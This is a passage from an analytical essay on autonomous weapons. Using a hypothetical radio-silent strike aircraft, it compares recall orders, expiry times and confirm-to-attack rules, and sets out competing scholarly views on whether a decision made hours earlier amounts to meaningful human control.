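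War also changes how quickly information about a target goes out of date. At Minab, according to Amnesty International, the wider strikes began at 09:45, and staff started calling parents to collect their children at about 10:00. Within a quarter of an hour, the number of people at the school gates no longer followed the usual Saturday pattern. An attack elsewhere in the northern valley at 01:00 could similarly send tank crews, ambulances and fleeing families onto the roads, and the information about several targets would then go out of date together.

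Some changes reverse themselves. Suppose a civilian lorry stops beside the tanks once every twenty hours on average and stays for half an hour. The chance of a lorry being there at any given moment is about 2.4%, and it hardly matters whether the last image is three hours old or ten. Much the same is true of a train on a bridge. An earlier observation gives limited protection against hazards like these, so a person or a machine has to look just before the attack.

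Buildings change slowly, but target lists are long. If 1% of sites change use each year, about 7% will have changed after seven years. A list of 1,000 sites with data that old would have nearly 70 wrong entries, and these errors would not show up in an hourly rate of change.

### Recalling an aircraft that cannot answer

Headquarters can stop a silent aircraft with a one-way recall order, but the aircraft proceeds unless it receives one. Somebody must first notice that something has changed, recognize that it matters and reach a person with the authority to cancel. The order must then reach the aircraft before it releases a bomb. If a bus parks beside the target at 02:15 and the people involved need the twenty minutes that passed at Djakovica, the order goes out at 02:35, five minutes after the attack window opens.

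Headquarters may not have seen the bus, because the sensor that took the 22:00 image could be over another valley by then, or cloud could hide the road. If no recall goes out, it may be because the scene is unchanged or because nobody is looking. Planners who rely on recall therefore have to specify which sensor will watch the target and until when. Without a sensor watching, it is hard to meet the legal duty to cancel an attack that becomes unlawful.

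Headquarters also cannot confirm that the aircraft received the recall order. The staff can repeat the order, but the aircraft stays silent whether it has turned back or heard nothing. Until they learn otherwise, they have to act as if the strike were still coming, keeping friendly troops out of the attack area and, where possible, warning anyone else in it.

An expiry time ends this uncertainty without any message. Permission lapses at 02:50 whether or not the radio works, so the staff can send people into the area once any bomb released before then has had time to land. They still rely on the aircraft's clock and software. Expiry does not protect against a change that happens before the deadline, and even a perfect clock would not have prevented the bombing of the school at Minab.

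Onboard checks stop the aircraft from firing if the scene differs from the conditions in the mission file, so they can detect some of the earlier changes. They are the only safeguard that both uses information from the moment of attack and works without radio, so jamming does not affect them.

But a check of this kind only tests whether the scene still matches the plan, and the plan may be wrong. If the aircraft had compared the Minab school with a picture from 2019, it would have found the wall, the gates and the building where the picture showed them, and it would have attacked. At Djakovica, a second look from the same height would probably have led to the same mistake. At Grdelica, a check in the last second would have come too late, unless the planners had chosen an empty place the bomb could still steer to.

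### The bombers that turned back

Planners can also reverse the default, so that the aircraft flies to a set point and returns unless it receives a message confirming the attack. The US Air Force adopted this arrangement for its nuclear bombers in the 1950s. Bombers on the ground were vulnerable to a surprise attack, so commanders wanted to launch them at the first serious warning, but that warning might be false. Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, proposed the arrangement in 1956, and it became known as "fail-safe".

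Under this procedure the bombers could take off on warning and fly to a point outside Soviet territory. They turned back there unless the crew had received a coded order to attack. They would therefore have returned if a broken radio, jamming or the destruction of headquarters had kept the order from reaching them. The Air Force later preferred the name "positive control", which describes the idea better because the attack required a positive act by someone in authority.

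An incident on 24 November 1961 shows why losing contact was a poor reason to attack. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, lost contact with both the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland and the air-defence headquarters in Colorado. A Soviet attack could have had the same effect, so crews on the ground prepared to take off. Then a B-52 crew flying near Thule reported that the base was intact, and the cause was found to be a fault at one relay station that had cut the lines. If the bombers had launched, their crews would have turned back because they had no order to attack.

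Fail-safe protects against a missing order but not against a wrong one. This weakness is central to the plot of the 1962 novel *Fail-Safe*, in which an electronic fault accidentally transmits a valid attack order. Another drawback of the real procedure was that, in a war, a bomber that missed a genuine order would have gone home. Strategic Air Command could accept that because it had hundreds of bombers and several ways of reaching them, whereas the brigade in version B may depend on one aircraft.

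The bombers also had crews, who could authenticate the order and would notice if something was badly wrong. The order conveyed only that the president had decided on war. It didn't include who was near the target, and the information about that might be months old. Fail-safe was designed to ensure that the decision was recent, but it did little to keep the target information current.

The same could easily happen on a silent mission. If the invented aircraft needs a "go" message at 02:15, the decision age for a strike at 02:30 falls from three and a half hours to fifteen minutes. But if the duty officer sends the message just because it is 02:15 and nobody has cancelled, the information is still four and a half hours old and the risk is still about 20%. Under the rule, the officer should confirm the attack only after a new look at the target, and should send nothing if no image is available.

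### What jamming does under each rule

"Proceed unless recalled" and "return unless confirmed" give different results only when messages fail to arrive. The table continues the illustration with 100 missions, a 5% hourly rate and a perfect observation at 02:15, after which headquarters immediately sends whatever message the rule requires. It leaves out on-board checks and errors in recognizing the target. An outdated strike is one that goes ahead after a decisive change.

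| Messages that reach the aircraft | Proceed unless recalled | Return unless confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80 right strikes, 1 outdated | 80 right strikes, 1 outdated |
| 90% | 80 right, 3 outdated | 72 right, 1 outdated |
| None | 80 right, 20 outdated | No strikes |

If jamming blocks every message, an aircraft that proceeds unless recalled carries out all the outdated strikes that headquarters tried to stop. The staff would not know the recall had failed, because they never expected an acknowledgement. An aircraft that returns unless confirmed carries out no strikes, so an opponent can protect every target in the valley with a jammer. Equipment faults and mountains that block messages have the same effects.

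Which failure is worse depends on how bad a wrong strike would be. With every message blocked, proceeding is better on average only if the commander considers a wrong strike less than four times as bad as a right one is good. If the ratio is nine, as in the stricter example, the aircraft should return. Proceeding might be justified against an isolated bunker that staff have watched for months, because conditions there change slowly. It is much harder to justify in a valley with a road through it.

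Planners can reduce the drawback of requiring confirmation by asking for it earlier, before the aircraft enters the area where they expect jamming. The bombers' turning point likewise lay outside Soviet territory. But an earlier confirmation leaves more time for the situation to change. If the last look at the target and the "go" message both come at 01:30, the chance of a decisive change before 02:30 is about 5%, compared with 1% for a look at 02:15. The 5% chance is still well below 20%, and planners can combine early confirmation with a later recall, an expiry time and the aircraft's own checks.

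An opponent may also try to forge messages. A forged recall would cancel a mission, but a forged confirmation could send an aircraft to attack after headquarters had decided against it. The confirmation should therefore require stronger proof of origin than the recall, and it should be valid for one mission on one night. It should not change the limits the commander signed. If it could add a target or widen the attack area, an officer with a few minutes and one new image would be issuing a new authorization without the lawyer or the target folder.

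## Does a decision made hours earlier count as control?

A recall order or a late confirmation can update a decision, but some silent aircraft will be unable to receive either. If someone authorizes a strike at 23:00 and such an aircraft carries it out at 02:30, writers on autonomous weapons disagree about whether that person controls the strike. Even Roff and Moyes (2016), early advocates of "meaningful human control", left open in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* how far away "in distance and/or time" a person can be and still have control.

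Hardly anyone thinks that having a person at the trigger is enough. Article 36 (2014) imagined someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. That person acts at the last possible second but controls nothing that matters, so a late decision does not by itself make control meaningful. The two sides disagree about whether control requires a decision that is both late and well informed.

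### Wood's case for yes

Wood argues that an early decision can be enough. On this view, machines have no will and make no decisions, but only turn inputs into outputs. Control depends on whether a person understands the machine well enough to use it for their own purpose. If so, it is a "will-extending" system, and the person keeps meaningful control of it even when nobody can communicate with it.

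Wood's main example resembles version C of the invented mission, the search for any member of a target class. A combatant wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends an autonomous weapon to do it. Any armoured vehicle it attacks there is one the combatant wanted destroyed. Suppose the combatant knows the weapon cannot reliably tell tanks from bulldozers, but takes some precautions and sends it anyway. If it hits a bulldozer, Wood still considers the weapon under control, because the combatant knowingly took the risk. Similarly, a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians may be inside, controls the grenade without controlling where each fragment goes.

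Each limit ties the weapon more closely to its user's purpose. Besides setting the area and time, the user can require several sensors to agree, raise the confidence threshold, or load a list of markings that rule out a target. Wood expects that longer distances and delays will call for more precautions, but says neither can remove control by itself.

Wood's argument requires users to know what the weapon does badly as well as what it does well. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* also starts from knowledge, and lists ignorance of the system, too much trust in it and a poor grasp of the surroundings as ways to lose control. All three can arise before take-off. Wood also assumes that users act in good faith, and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. Wood does not claim that a controlled strike is always lawful or right.

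Sean Welsh distinguishes a policy loop from a firing loop in The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*. In the policy loop, someone sets the rules for what a weapon may attack. In the firing loop, a person or a machine applies those rules to an actual object. The Patriot air-defence system has people in both loops, because programmers write its targeting rules and an operator must confirm each engagement. A mine has people only in the policy loop.

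Wood argues that the policy loop is the one that matters. Welsh, who was stricter, wanted people in both loops wherever the pace of fighting allowed it, with exceptions for anti-tank and naval mines, which states have long accepted, and for defences against fast-moving objects. A silent strike aircraft fits neither exception. A person would often have time to look at the target at 02:30, but the aircraft cannot send a picture.

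### When the will is already gone

Wood contrasts will-extending systems with "will-offloading" ones, which lead people to hand over their judgement. The main example is decision-support software that recommends targets. Because the recommendation comes first, it influences everything the person thinks afterwards. Someone who trusts the software more than their own judgement ends up approving every strike it proposes without controlling any of them. A 2026 ChinaTalk interview with Michael Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, similarly presents generals who trust their dashboards too much as a greater risk than killer drones.

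This reverses the usual ranking, since a weapon that nobody can stop may be under better control than one that fires only after a person clicks. That is plausible when the planning is careful. But Wood compares a conscientious user of autonomous weapons with a typical user of decision-support software. Wood writes that the first "must, in advance, consider the full context of the engagement". They should, but nothing makes them do it, and an aircraft can take off just as easily with a carelessly prepared mission file.

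One mission can also involve both kinds of system. If the commander in version B approved six tanks proposed by software without assessing them, the aircraft would extend a will that the commander had already offloaded to the software. By Wood's theory, nobody would meaningfully control that strike, however tight the geofence. Wood's "yes" therefore depends on what people did between 22:00 and 23:00, which can't be determined from the limits in the mission file.

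### Artillery, missiles and mines

History provides the other argument for counting an earlier decision as control. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of autonomous weapons, proposed that commanders must have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have fired weapons without such awareness since at least the catapult, and that a thrown rock could never be called back. Almost no weapon has met this definition of control, so it cannot be used to identify what is new about autonomy.

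They propose three requirements instead. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure the attack is lawful. The weapon must be properly designed and tested, and its operators trained. A fire-and-forget missile, which needs no guidance from its crew after launch, can meet all three because trained crews know how it behaves and where it fails. Wood adds long-range artillery and anti-tank mines to the comparison.

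These weapons differ in how much a person settles before letting go.

| Weapon | What a person settles | What remains open | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | The point of aim | Scatter around that point | A minute or two |
| Cruise missile sent to coordinates | The building or position | Small course corrections | Up to a few hours |
| Missile locked on before launch | The particular object | How to follow it | Seconds or minutes |
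| Missile that searches an area | The type of object and the area | Which object it hits | Minutes |
| Anti-tank mine | The place and the trigger | Which vehicle sets it off, and when | Days to years |

Version A, the strike on a fixed building, closely resembles a cruise missile strike. A cruise missile may also fly for hours to a position that people chose. Anyone who thinks people control cruise missiles has to accept that a delay of two or three hours does not by itself remove control.

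Artillery gives version C much less support. A gunner who shells a crossroads may not know who is there but has decided where the shell will land. In version C, the commander has decided on a rule, and where the bomb lands depends on which vehicle in the valley the software accepts. The aircraft may well be safer, as a supporter could argue, because it at least looks for a match, while a shell hits whatever is at the crossroads. But that would reduce harm without giving the commander more control, just as a gunner who let a careful stranger choose the targets might kill fewer civilians but would have less control over who was killed.

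The commander at 23:00 could not have named the vehicle that the rule would pick out at 02:30, whereas the gunner could have pointed to the crossroads on a map. Wood would object that the rule remains entirely the commander's because the software, unlike the stranger, has no will. That is correct about who wrote the rule, but it does not change what the commander knew about the target.

Mines are the accepted weapon most like version C, because nobody chooses the particular victim, but they also provide evidence for the other side. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) notes that the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off but allows those that a soldier detonates by command. A Claymore mine is therefore legal under the treaty if a soldier triggers it, but not if it is rigged to a tripwire. However, the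 treaty does not cover anti-tank mines, the kind Wood has in mind. States seem to have tolerated victim-operated weapons more readily when the victim was likely to be military, which has more to do with a predictable setting than with who controls the moment of firing.

An even older rule is closer to the silent mission. A 1907 Hague convention allowed unanchored contact mines at sea only if they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. Its drafters clearly thought the loss of control was dangerous but accepted it for a fixed time, much as a commander does by setting an expiry time in a mission file. The hypothetical aircraft would break a one-hour limit counted from midnight, but not one that counted only the twenty minutes in which it may attack.

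### Control over each attack

Article 36's original phrase was "meaningful human control over individual attacks", according to *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016), though a shorter version caught on. The words "over individual attacks" matter a great deal here. Human Rights Watch also wants people to control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* similarly calls for control at the most basic tactical level, so a general's approval of a campaign would not count as control over each strike in it.

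Human Rights Watch wants a person to judge each situation by applying principles and past experience to facts that no rule fully covers. It also values empathy, which can stop someone from killing only if that person still has a say in whom to attack and when. It prefers the word "control" to the American term "judgment" partly because control is more likely to include the power to reverse a machine's decision about a particular attack, which nobody can do with an aircraft that cannot receive messages.

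On these grounds, version B is better than version C, even if no one can stop either. In version B, the commander at 23:00 can think about six particular tanks and the people inside or beside them, while in version C the commander has only a description.

Wood calls the individual-attack standard a ban in disguise, because no off-the-loop weapon could meet it. This objection should matter little to Human Rights Watch, since the same memorandum openly demands a ban. The organization's later work calls for a treaty against weapons that "inherently operate without meaningful human control" or that target people. The word "inherently" would leave room for argument about whether the treaty covers an aircraft that flies version A one night and version C the next.

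Wood's more damaging criticism is that the standard would ban weapons that few people oppose. Horowitz and Scharre report that by 2015 at least 30 countries had defences that could shoot down incoming rockets, missiles or aircraft without an operator approving each shot. A weapon that scatters several warheads over an area might also count as making several attacks, none of which a person controls individually.

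The charge is a valid objection to a rule that a person must approve every engagement, but it doesn't show that a silent strike aircraft is under control. A ship's crew can watch the ship's gun working and switch it off, and the gun is meant to shoot at things already flying towards the ship. The silent aircraft searches for targets on land without anyone monitoring it.

What counts as an individual attack is also somewhat unclear. Wood notes that in the law of war an attack can be a concerted effort made up of many strikes. If the whole flight in version C counts as one attack, the commander has formally authorized an individual attack by signing once for two bombs on two vehicles that nobody had seen. Article 36's insistence on the tactical level does not rule out this reading, because a flight by a single aircraft is already tactical. But Human Rights Watch's reasons only make sense if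 a person considers the particular target.

Some critics may be closer to Wood's view than the slogan suggests. Wood quotes a later passage in which Heather Roff, who wrote the 2016 paper with Moyes, describes the idea as being about "processes and rules created, instituted, and governed by humans".

### Three roles and five levels

Amoroso and Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher, make a more detailed case that a decision made hours earlier does not count as control in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. They think control is meaningful only if people can play three roles. Someone must be a fail-safe, able to catch a mistake before it kills civilians. Someone must be in a position to bear criminal responsibility, which would prevent the responsibility gap that worried Sparrow. And the decision to take a life must come from a moral agent, which a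 machine is not.

Radio silence weakens the fail-safe role most. In tests designed to fool it, image-recognition software has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a person would have spotted at once. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that even software that made fewer mistakes than people on average would still make some that a person would have caught. In the invented mission, nobody can act as the fail-safe after midnight unless the aircraft can receive a recall order and someone is watching the target.

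The role of moral agent is less of a problem for versions A and B. A commander who orders an attack on a barracks or a tank decides that the people inside may die, usually without knowing who they are, as does anyone who orders an ordinary air strike. If that decision doesn't count as moral agency, the same objection applies to most bombing.

To turn the roles into rules, they adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, an earlier report by Amoroso and Tamburrini, sets out the scale as follows:

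| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them |
| 3 | A program selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks according to goals fixed at planning or activation, with no further human involvement |

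Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for all weapons, and states would have to agree internationally on any exception. Defences such as the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome could operate at level 4. This answers Wood's point about accepted defensive weapons without giving up control elsewhere. Level 5, which closely matches version C, would be incompatible with meaningful control.

Amoroso and Tamburrini consider geofences and time windows, which they call "boxed autonomy". They find such constraints insufficient unless the limits are so tight that each targeting decision reliably traces back to a person. They give no maximum area or duration, so readers have to infer the boundary from their examples.

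In one example, a crew fires several missiles at "that specific line of enemy tanks", and the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Each missile in a sense picks its own target, but the order is so precise that they place the attack at level 1. In another example, a British Brimstone missile searches a "kill box" for anything that fits its target description. They call this a borderline case but would not allow it as an exception, because they find a link missing between the human decision and the object hit. They are more worried about the Harpy NG, a newer version of the Israeli radar-hunting drone, which can circle for up to nine hours while civilians or radars move below.

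Version B's order is as precise as the one in the first example, but the missiles in that example reach the line of tanks soon after launch, while it is still there. In Version B, four and a half hours have passed since the image was taken, and the line may have gone. Version C resembles the Brimstone search, but with a much longer flight beforehand.

The early Brimstone missile could operate only autonomously. Britain judged this incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a modified version that let crews select targets with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite this as a sign that even the users of such weapons dispute whether brief autonomy in attack is acceptable. The case is good evidence about Afghanistan, where fighters and civilians used the same roads, but the Royal Air Force might have accepted the autonomous mode against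 a tank column in open country.

The Dutch government has argued that commanders exercise control in a "wider loop", through planning. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this may work for targets that can be identified and mapped in advance, but not for those that appear later. For those later targets, the state still owes civilians a duty of care but has given up its means of fulfilling it. Even for a planned target, Amoroso and Tamburrini would let an autonomous weapon attack only at level 3, with a person confirming that nothing relevant has changed.

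Version A meets level 1 if it counts as an ordinary guided weapon, because a person selected the building. If it counts as an autonomous weapon with a planned target, it needs a late confirmation. The classification hardly matters for a missile that flies for one minute, but it matters a lot for an aircraft that arrives three and a half hours after the signature, because the school may have filled or emptied in the meantime.

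Amoroso and Tamburrini also discuss two philosophers who are more confident about early decisions. Susanne Burri argues that a conscientious commander will use such weapons only where conditions make the attack permissible. Johannes Himmelreich says that a commander controls an outcome if the same order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not occur without that order. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that commanders must then be confident that the battlefield resembles the one they imagined, and that this confidence falls as the scene becomes more crowded and less certain. Himmelreich's test can tolerate some risk, but a commander who does not know how quickly the situation changes cannot tell whether an order meets the test.

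### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic may see every reason to run outside and help someone, and still be unable to do it. Staying inside comes from that person's mind, but the person lacks the right kind of control. The paper extends this theory to people acting through machines and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

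The first is tracking. A system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend. For example, it would have to behave differently if children were near the target. A system can give the right answer and still fail this test, because the test depends on what the system would do in other circumstances. One program learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, since most of its wolf photographs had been taken in winter. It did well on similar pictures but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

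The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but leave responsibility to the commander, while the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the weapon. Neither has both kinds of understanding, so the weapon does not meet the condition. A well-prepared advance control directive might meet it for a silent mission, even if nobody could contact the aircraft after midnight.

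In their view, current autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition for two reasons. The software cannot follow the reasoning that the law requires, such as weighing civilian harm against military advantage. It also cannot adapt to all the morally relevant features of a battlefield, where it might have to distinguish ordinary civilians from those who seem to be taking part in armed resistance.

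This verdict concerns only unsupervised attacks in unstructured surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda, who looked for control in NATO's planning procedures, that a person can have control from far away in space and time. They doubt only that existing procedures ensure enough understanding. They also suggest that designers can satisfy tracking by simplifying the surroundings. For example, a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists might be under control on a road without them.

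A strike area without civilians would help in the same way, so their position is closer to Wood's than Wood acknowledges. But road engineers can build a separate lane and keep it clear, whereas a commander can only choose a valley that looks empty and estimate how long it will stay empty.

### What the thermostat shows

Wood argues against tracking using the example of an office thermostat. The owner sets it to 72°F, and it heats or cools the room to stay at that temperature. One day a colleague is coming whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous. That gives the owner a moral reason to turn up the heat, but the thermostat cannot respond to it. A smarter model might even cool the room because the owner is wearing a thick sweater. Wood says the owner has simply forgotten about the colleague and still controls the thermostat, even if the owner can change the setting only early in the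 morning.

Wood is right that forgetting differs from losing control, but the owner in this example could have thought of the colleague before setting the temperature. Suppose instead that the colleague calls at noon to arrange the visit. The owner now knows of a strong reason to warm the room but cannot do so. The owner still caused the cold, and may deserve blame for buying a thermostat that locks, but does not control the temperature when it matters. A commander who learns at 01:00 that friendly troops have captured the target, and who cannot reach the aircraft, is in the same position.

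Both sides appeal to Fischer and Ravizza, who require the process behind an action to respond to strong reasons in a broad enough range of circumstances. The owner and thermostat together meet that test in the morning. After the setting locks, they respond only to reasons the owner had already taken into account.

Tracing also shows why blame is poor evidence of control. Drunk drivers are responsible for a crash because they chose to drink, even though they may have been unable to drive properly by the time they crashed. Similarly, a commander can be fully responsible for a strike at 02:30 without controlling anything at that time. Wood says that someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun and uses it negligently. That may well be true, but the shooter has no control over who gets hit.

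Wood replies that nobody fully controls outcomes. Wind can move a bullet, and it would be strange if people had meaningful control of their rifles only in fine weather. This is a fair reason to treat control as a matter of degree. But a bullet is usually in the air for a second or two, and far fewer new reasons not to shoot can arise in that time than in the two and a half hours after midnight.

The grid-square example has a related problem even if nothing changes after launch. A combatant who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in D-14 presumably does not want to destroy an armoured ambulance. The weapon may attack it anyway, because it has only a description of the targets, not the user's purpose. Wood could answer that a competent user would have excluded ambulances. That is right in this case, but a user can exclude only the exceptions that someone thinks of before launch.

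### The three versions under each view

None of these writers has judged the invented mission, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their arguments. The verdicts are based on the assumptions that the aircraft cannot receive messages after midnight and that the commander has examined the target and understands the mission file.

| View | A: fixed building | B: six particular tanks | C: any vehicle of one class |
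|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled, if the commander knows what the software confuses and limits the search accordingly |
| Welsh | People set the rules and chose the target | The same, if the aircraft finds the same six | People set the rules, but nobody is in the firing loop |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Controlled, if the 22:00 information is enough to judge lawfulness | The same condition, which is harder to meet | Only with good knowledge of the valley and the error rate |
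| Human Rights Watch | Arguable, since people chose the building but cannot stop the strike | Doubtful, especially if the tanks have moved | Not controlled |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Probably controlled, but a late confirmation may be necessary | Controlled on a short flight, doubtful after several hours | Not controlled |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Doubtful if the building's use may change | Possible, if the conditions cover the changes that matter | Not controlled in a valley with farms and a road |

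Most rows get stricter from left to right, but the last one does not fully follow that pattern. In version A, people make nearly all the choices, and the aircraft then checks almost nothing about the scene. Unlike that aircraft, the one in version B can respond to some of the commander's reasons at the moment of attack, because its conditions cover nearby vehicles and the number of tanks. Adding a camera check to version A would give the software more to do and could improve human control in this sense.

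### Why the verdicts differ

Changing one feature of the mission at a time shows which of them the disagreement depends on.

Suppose the aircraft in version C starts from just outside the valley and attacks ten minutes after a new image. At the earlier illustrative rate of 5% an hour, the chance of a decisive change falls from about 20% to under 1%. The lower risk is welcome, but the critics would still object, as Amoroso and Tamburrini do to the Brimstone search, which takes only minutes. Yet most of them do not deny that people control a cruise missile that flies for hours to a building. Elapsed time therefore matters because facts can change while people cannot respond, and none of these writers sets a number of hours after which control ends.

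If the flight is long again but someone can stop the strike, Wood would treat that ability as a useful precaution but not a condition of control. For Amoroso and Tamburrini, it could decide whether version A counts as control. A "return unless confirmed" rule, with an officer looking at the building again before confirming, would provide the late human check they ask for at level 3. The same procedure would help in version B if the officer could still identify the six tanks. It would not be enough in version C, because the officer would be approving a search without knowing which vehicle the software would select.

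A blind recall order provides less control. It lets headquarters abort the strike, but level 4 also requires supervision. A separate sensor over the valley might show the officers the vehicles below, but not which one the software was about to accept. In any case, Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow level 4 only for defensive weapons.

The writers would disagree less if the setting were more predictable. If version C took place in a desert that the staff knew to be empty of civilians, Wood would have less to worry about, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven might accept it. Horowitz similarly suggests, as a rule of thumb, that autonomous weapons are easier to use accountably on a "cleaner" battlefield. He can imagine a future uncrewed jet having permission to attack enemy bombers, with the commander who approved the mission accountable for it, but he considers an autonomous tank a much harder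 case. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still want a person to confirm that the desert was empty, and Human Rights Watch would still object that no person had considered the particular target.

The remaining disagreement is about who picks the target. The critics reject version C but might accept version B, because in B a person has chosen these particular tanks. Wood thinks the change only makes the outcome more predictable. The critics still need to say what choosing involves. Gubrud (2015) asked whether an operator can select a target by its name, type, location, description or behaviour, and warned that the answers might become more permissive as technology advances. If the six tanks have scattered and the aircraft accepts any tank of the right model, Wood would say that the commander had taken a greater risk, while Human Rights Watch would say that the commander had stopped choosing the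 target.
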